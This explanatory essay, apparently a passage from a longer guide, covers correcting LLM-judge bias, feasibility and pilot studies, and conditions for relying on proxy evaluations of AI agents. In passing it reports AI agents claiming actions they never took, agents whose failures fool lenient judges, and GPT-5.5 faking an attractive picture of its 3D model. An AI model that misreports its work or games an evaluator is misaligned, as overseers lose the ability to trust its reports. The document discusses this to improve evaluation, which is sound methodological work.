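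Reusing a correction on a new agent is riskier. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows for a different success rate, but it is valid only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new version, which succeeds on 80% of runs, also fails more convincingly, so that the judge passes 60% of its bad runs instead of 40%, the formula estimates its success rate at 87%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the effect of such a mismatch is proportional to 1/*J*, where *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and that it can badly distort comparisons between models that share one correction.

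The distortion can be very large when the judge is very lenient. The GPT-4.1-mini judge in Im's study passed 98.5% of the τ²-bench conversations that the benchmark passed and 92.3% of those it failed, so *J* is only about 0.06. Dividing by *J* turns a one-point error in the judge's pass rate into an error of about 16 points. New tasks can cause the same problem as new agents. In the Amazon study, a correction for customer type didn't carry over to types that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Training or selecting agents on the proxy makes a mismatch more likely because it favours agents whose failures the proxy passes, so a developer who has done this needs new human scores afterwards.

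None of these methods can correct a mistake that the human raters make too. Suppose 20 of the 110 runs that people passed contain an invented action that the raters missed. The true pass rate is 45%, but the corrected estimate is still 55%. More scores from the same raters would only make that estimate more precise.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer can therefore treat ordinary raters as the proxy and correct their scores with a smaller number of expert reviews or verified outcomes. The raters or outputs in the sample may also differ from those in real use. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses this by having a model imitate raters with particular social and demographic characteristics, then combining those imperfect ratings with the real ones.

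Small samples can also miss rare faults. If the sample shows no disagreement, the estimate is calculated as if the judge were flawless. But after 30 runs without a disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be almost 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary runs for each condition, one false accept and one false reject, and disclosing them.

### Reporting a corrected result

Arawjo's simulations show that it is unsafe to analyse a judge's scores as if people had given them, even after finding high agreement with people, as many researchers do. Tests on uncorrected scores often found a difference between two conditions that were truly equal. For ratings on a scale, this risk was greatest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, any remaining bias looks statistically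 significant. Kappa on pass-or-fail verdicts was a better guide to the risk, but in one setting, tests using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses simulated scores, a developer tells a model to write feedback more plainly. The new version is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but it is also shorter, and the judge favors longer feedback. The judge therefore scores the two versions almost equally, and the developer concludes that the change did nothing. The judge's agreement with the developer on a hand-scored sample is 0.83, which is high enough to make the judge seem reliable.

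Arawjo therefore advises correcting the scores even when agreement looks good. In proposed guidelines, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute also ask for confidence intervals and some treatment of judges' errors, but Arawjo finds that such guidance often doesn't specify which methods to use. Existing practice is far behind, since only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

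According to Arawjo's checklist, researchers should publish the judge's exact version and prompt, how they built and validated it, how they chose the runs for human scoring, who the raters were, and how much the raters agreed. They should also report ρ² in each condition, the correction used, the corrected result with its interval, and the number of human scores that would give the same precision. In the worked example, they would report a raw pass rate of 70% on 2,000 runs, a ρ² of 0.35 on 200 randomly chosen human-scored runs, and a corrected pass rate of 55%. The weighted estimate gives a 95% interval of 49% to 61%, which is as precise as about 294 human scores.

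## What a feasibility study may conclude from a proxy

Correcting a proxy can take hundreds of human scores. A team trying out a new idea may only want to know whether it deserves a proper test, which is what a feasibility study is for. Medical researchers have developed detailed guidance on what such a study can conclude.

### Pilot trials in medicine

Before a large trial, medical researchers often run a small one to look for problems. CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, has an extension for these studies. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) defines a feasibility study as a study of whether researchers can and should carry out a future trial, and how. A pilot study is a feasibility study that runs all or part of the future trial on a smaller scale.

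They advise against using a pilot to test whether the treatment works, because pilots usually have too few participants to show this. A pilot should instead measure things like how many patients agree to take part and how many stay to the end.

Researchers should also decide in advance which results would justify going on to a full trial. The UK's National Institute for Health Research, a public funder, expects applicants to state these progression criteria. DECISION+, a pilot of a training programme for family doctors on antibiotic use, had four: at least 50% of the practices contacted would take part, 70% of the recruited doctors would attend all three workshops, their average satisfaction would reach 65%, and each questionnaire would have less than 10% of its data missing. Only 24% of practices agreed to take part. The researchers concluded that they should change the protocol, not that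 the trial was impossible.

Eldridge and colleagues also prefer to treat such criteria as guidelines, because small studies give uncertain estimates. If half of all practices were willing and a pilot contacted 20, there would be about a 41% chance that fewer than 10 would agree. Many investigators therefore use a traffic-light system. They stop if the result is below a lower threshold, continue if it is above a higher one, and in between continue only if they can fix the problem.

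Pilot trials sometimes measure a surrogate, such as a patient's daily step count instead of clinical measures of heart disease. The researchers then have to say that they are assessing *potential* effectiveness, and they need enough participants to assess it. Such assessments are rare in pilot trials but common in phase II drug trials, which help a sponsor decide whether to pay for a larger trial. Many small studies of AI agents are closer to phase II trials, because they are meant to find out whether a method looks promising as well as whether the study is feasible.

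### The case for a proxy at this stage

Some feasibility questions don't require any measure of quality. A team can record how many runs finish, what each one costs and how often an LLM judge returns a usable verdict. The team needs a proxy only if it also wants to know whether the method shows promise.

The main argument for using a proxy in a feasibility study is that the study only claims a method is worth testing, which can be true even if the method turns out not to work. Human scoring may also take more time than the rest of the study. Collecting 200 human scores can take more than 200 hours, while an engineer might build and run the method in a few days.

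If a proxy overrates a method, the next study can reveal the mistake, provided that people score the work instead of the same proxy. A mistake is less likely to be found when the proxy underrates a good method, because a team that abandons a method is unlikely to test it again. Checks that reject valid work, as many SWE-bench Verified tests did, are therefore a particular danger in a feasibility study.

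### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 30% of the methods a team might try really improve an agent's work. The proxy passes 80% of the methods that work and 30% of those that don't. With these invented rates, 100 methods would divide like this:

| | Proxy passes | Proxy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method works | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Method doesn't work | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

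Of the 45 methods that pass, 24 work, so a pass raises the chance that a method works from 30% to about 53%. A fail lowers it to about 11%. A team that announced an improvement after every pass would be wrong about 47% of the time, but a 53% chance may be enough to justify paying for human scoring.

Whether a proxy result should decide if a team runs a human-scored study depends on how much expert time the study takes and how much a working method is worth. Suppose the study takes 400 hours of expert time and always gives the right answer, while the proxy takes almost none. Studying the 45 methods that passed the proxy would take 18,000 hours and find 24 that work, or 750 hours for each. Studying the 55 that failed would take 22,000 hours and find six, or about 3,700 hours for each. The proxy should therefore affect the decision only if a working method is worth between 750 and about 3,700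 hours of expert time. Above that range, the team should run the study even after a fail, and below it, the study isn't worth running even after a pass.

The value of a pass also depends on the assumed rates and on how the team uses the proxy:

| Change to the example | Chance that a passing method works |
|---|---|
| No change | 53% |
| Only 10% of methods work | 23% |
| Proxy passes half of the methods that don't work | 41% |
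| Proxy passes both kinds of method equally often | 30% |
| Team tries five versions of each method and counts any pass | 34% |
| A second proxy with the same rates and independent errors also passes it | 75% |

The fourth row supports a common objection, that an uninformative proxy can't justify even a decision to continue, because the team learns nothing from a pass. Very lenient proxies are almost as uninformative. If a proxy passed good and bad methods as often as Im's GPT-4.1-mini judge passed successful and failed conversations, respectively, a pass would raise the chance that a method is good from 30% to only 31%.

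The fifth row shows the effect of testing new versions of a method until one passes. If the proxy's errors on the five versions are independent, a method that doesn't work has an 83% chance of at least one pass.

These rates describe verdicts on whole methods, so a team can't infer them from a judge's accuracy on single transcripts. To measure them, the team would have to compare the proxy's verdicts on many methods with the results of later human-scored studies. Few teams will have the data for these comparisons, so the calculation is mainly useful for checking how good a proxy would need to be.

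### Scores that match the claim

Some of the most useful feasibility results don't involve a proxy. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. That August it began a larger experiment, which again required developers to do some work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have changed who took part, and time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. This is a feasibility finding in the medical sense because it concerns whether researchers can still run the experiment.

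A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the main problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

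The task was to make the script faster and the score was its running time, so the proxy was close to a direct measurement of the target. The score doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it also doesn't measure whether another researcher could understand the new code. The bigger limit is that the study used only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success. The result supports a claim about that task and suggests that the design is practical, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 makes AI research in general 1.8 times faster. METR presents the work as a pilot of a method and publishes it as a research note, a category it labels "unpolished".

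A feasibility study can also test the proxy itself. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge can score how an agent reaches its answer. They wrote checklists with a total of 133 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent used a search tool to find the results of a race. The checklists covered 15 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and five new tasks. The judge, GPT-4.1, answered the questions for three agents using the full record of each run, which came to about 750,000 tokens on one task.

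The judge's answers matched human annotations 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. If people answered "yes" about as often as the judge did, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.9, so chance explains little of the agreement. This is good evidence that automatic scoring of the process is feasible, because the researchers compared the proxy with the human judgement it was meant to replace. The study was small, though, with only 20 tasks and one agent framework.

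A high score for following the process doesn't mean the answer is right. One task was to add up the points that drivers over 28 scored in a Formula 1 race. The GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 97 out of 100 for its process but gave a wrong answer. The GPT-4.1 agent got the right answer but scored 84 because it did the addition without running code. On the 15 GAIA tasks, the o3-mini agent scored 44 for process and answered six correctly, while the GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 70 and answered five correctly.

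Gritta and colleagues conclude that process and accuracy are different qualities, and their results support this. They also describe GPT-4.1-mini's process on the Formula 1 task as "ultimately safer" than o3-mini's if used in a critical application. That may be true, but the claim goes beyond the evidence because the study measured compliance with a checklist, not harm.

### When the question is quality

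A proxy is hardest to defend when the study is meant to find out whether agents can do good work, because a researcher who uses a language model to recognise good work has already assumed part of the answer. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of AI-written research, an automatic reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, but experts rejected both final papers. A feasibility study that relied on the tool could have reported that agents were ready to write publishable research.

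*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) acknowledges this problem. It describes a system that generates scientific hypotheses over eight rounds, with one model speculating and another criticising its ideas. A language model then rates the feasibility of each hypothesis as low, medium or high. Rodríguez Álvarez calls this "partial circularity" and treats the rating as a rubric score, not as expert validation. The main measure combines this rating with automatic checks of qualities such as specificity and novelty. The paper calls hypotheses that pass the basic checks structurally valid, not scientifically valid.

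The circularity may be worse than the paper suggests, because the same Gemini model criticised the hypotheses during the eight rounds and rated them at the end. The full system therefore had repeated chances to adapt its hypotheses to what that model rated highly, while a model prompted directly for hypotheses had none. This could explain part of any advantage over direct prompting.

The novelty measure probably favoured the full system too. It compared the wording of each hypothesis with the output of two simpler methods, direct prompting and self-reflection (where a model revises its own ideas). Hypotheses from those methods were likely to resemble others from the same method. Even so, self-reflection produced the highest rate of hypotheses that were both structurally valid and highly novel, so Rodríguez Álvarez doesn't claim that the full system is better in general.

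The study had 180 runs but only three independent blocks, two on desalination and one on parliamentary deadlock. Even if two methods were equally good, one would beat the other in all three blocks by chance one time in four. The paper therefore describes its comparisons as exploratory. It can reasonably conclude that the system runs, since all 180 runs finished, and that different designs produce different profiles on these scores. Specialists would have to judge whether any of the hypotheses are worth testing.

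A small study with human scores may answer questions about quality better than a large one without them. In *Data Journalist Agent*, Lin, El and colleagues (2026) tested Data2Story, a system that turns a dataset into an interactive news article. They paired 18 of its articles with ones published by professionals, and 53 people rated articles without knowing who had written them. The raters scored features such as visual design, pacing and the value of the insights, and chose the article they preferred overall.

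The researchers also had agents click and scroll through the articles, as a "cost-saving proxy" for readers. But they cite the human ratings when they report that Data2Story's articles compare well. They also conclude that the professionals' articles were clearly better in angle, creative design and presentation. A separate automatic check supports their claim that readers can trace the system's statements to data or a source, though they note that a traceable statement may still be wrong.

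Data2Story isn't presented as a feasibility study, but it addresses the similar question of whether an agent could assist data journalists. General readers are suitable judges of whether an article is engaging, but less suitable judges of whether its statistics are sound. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and even a precise estimate from the browsing agents would not have shown what readers thought.

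### Changing the proxy

A result from one proxy may depend on a choice that seemed unimportant, such as which model plays the customer. A proxy-sensitivity test repeats the evaluation with another reasonable proxy to see whether the conclusion changes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, argue that researchers who rely heavily on simulated people must either justify them with evidence from real people or report such a test. A simulated customer who always cooperates can make an agent look too reliable, while one who takes everything literally can make it look too weak. The paper's examples are hypothetical study designs, so they don't show how large these effects are.

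*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks from the τ²-bench family, with seven different models playing the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. With one attempt per task, chance could have produced a spread of about 6 points, but not 15. On the airline tasks, the range was 64% to 92%. A team that changed its user simulator between testing an old agent and a new one could therefore report a large improvement even if the new agent was no better.

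An agent can also get full credit for a task that has become easier, and the success rate won't show the change. In 24.4% of successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average.

An LLM judge scored whether the simulators had followed their instructions, so Jain and Sandhu had to check the judge too. For the telephone-company tasks, they used code to find 54 conversations in which the simulated customer had failed to make a required change to its device. The judge had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them. Counting these failures lowered the scores but didn't change the order of the simulators, which makes the ranking on these tasks more credible, but not the absolute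 scores.

Only one author reviewed a sample of the judge's criteria and verdicts, and the review led to two changes in the procedure. Jain and Sandhu consider the most important next step to be a blinded human study that reports agreement figures. Their use of a proxy result is appropriate because they show that the choice of simulator can change a benchmark's result, and they leave the accuracy of their own measure for people to test.

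As with panels of LLM judges, agreement between two proxies is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. If they always gave the same verdict, passing the second would leave the chance that a method works at 53% instead of raising it to 75%. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one judge prefers the old agent and another the new one, the team should read the transcripts they disagree on before deciding whether to continue.

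### When a pilot becomes a finding

Medicine's experience suggests that authors are often partly responsible when people cite a feasibility study as a finding, though critics can object that people will do this however modestly authors describe their work. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* reports that many published pilots overemphasize hypothesis tests, lack clear feasibility objectives, and don't mention that they were meant to inform a later study. Some researchers call a study a pilot merely because it is small, without clearly intending to run a larger one.

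Selective publication would make the problem worse. If teams in the worked example published only the methods that passed, 21 of the 45 published methods wouldn't work, and each would come with a favourable number. People can easily quote a figure such as "1.8 times faster" without mentioning that it comes from one task.

Authors can make misuse of their results less likely, even though they can't control how others cite them. Eldridge and colleagues recommend identifying the study as a pilot or feasibility trial in its title and stating whether the larger trial is likely to go ahead. The second recommendation is especially relevant to proxies, because the next study can catch mistakes only if it takes place. If nobody plans to have people score the work, the proxy result is in effect the final result and needs the same evidence as any other claim about quality.

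### Conditions for relying on a proxy

Suppose the airline's developers write new instructions, hoping to make its agent follow the policy and stop reporting actions it didn't take. The database check can't detect these false reports, so the developers choose an LLM judge that sees the policy and the full transcript and checks that every action the agent reports has a matching tool call.

The developers should set the judge's model, prompt and pass mark before they see any results, and say how many versions of the instructions they tried. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the judge or the instructions until they got a pass. They can still repair a fault. Eldridge and colleagues allow changes to a pilot's methods if researchers report and explain them. In one surgical pilot, patients in the comparison group were getting early surgery by mistake, so the researchers changed the procedure after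 assigning 11 patients. If the developers have to repair the judge, they should use it to score both versions of the agent again, on new conversations.

The progression criteria should require a large difference, because proxies are unreliable at ranking agents that are nearly equal. The developers might continue if the new version's pass rate is at least 15 percentage points higher, stop if the gain is less than 5 points, and investigate if it falls in between. With 200 independent conversations for each version and pass rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. If the judge treats both versions alike, instructions with no effect would almost never reach the 15-point threshold, while a true gain of 20 points would reach it about 85% of the time. If the judge's bias could differ between the versions by more than a few points, the threshold should be higher.

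People should also check some of the study's own conversations, even if the judge did well on earlier agents. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that opened an agent's files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted 3.3% of the work across four earlier models, the same share as people did. On two newer models, it "badly overshot" the human rate. Matching such a low overall rate is weak evidence that the judge accepts the right work. New models may also produce work that looks better than it is. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D model.

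For the airline agent, an expert could read 20 randomly chosen conversations that the judge passed from each version, without knowing which version produced them. The developers might agree in advance to stop the study if the expert rejects more than five from either version. If half of a version's passing conversations were really unacceptable, this rule would stop the study 98% of the time. If a tenth were, it would do so about 1% of the time, and if 30% were, slightly more than half the time. This check can reveal a serious fault in the proxy, but it is too small to give a precise corrected estimate. The expert should also read some of the conversations that the judge failed, because a judge that wrongly rejects good work could lead the developers to abandon useful instructions.

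These human scores can also help in planning the later trial, because its size depends on how much human scores vary, which a proxy may not show. Eldridge and colleagues cite a recommendation of 10 to 75 participants per group for pilots that estimate this kind of variation, with more needed when the expected effect is smaller.

Finally, the developers should repeat the comparison with a judge from another company and with a different model simulating the customer, then report all the results. If the gain disappears under either change, the original score isn't a good enough reason to continue.

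If the study meets these conditions, the developers could report that "on 200 simulated conversations per version, the new instructions raised the judge's pass rate from 52% to 70%, which meets our threshold for a human-scored trial but does not show that customers get better service." They could not report that the new instructions improve customer service by 18 points, because that figure is the change in the judge's pass rate, and they haven't yet measured how much of it people would recognise as better service.
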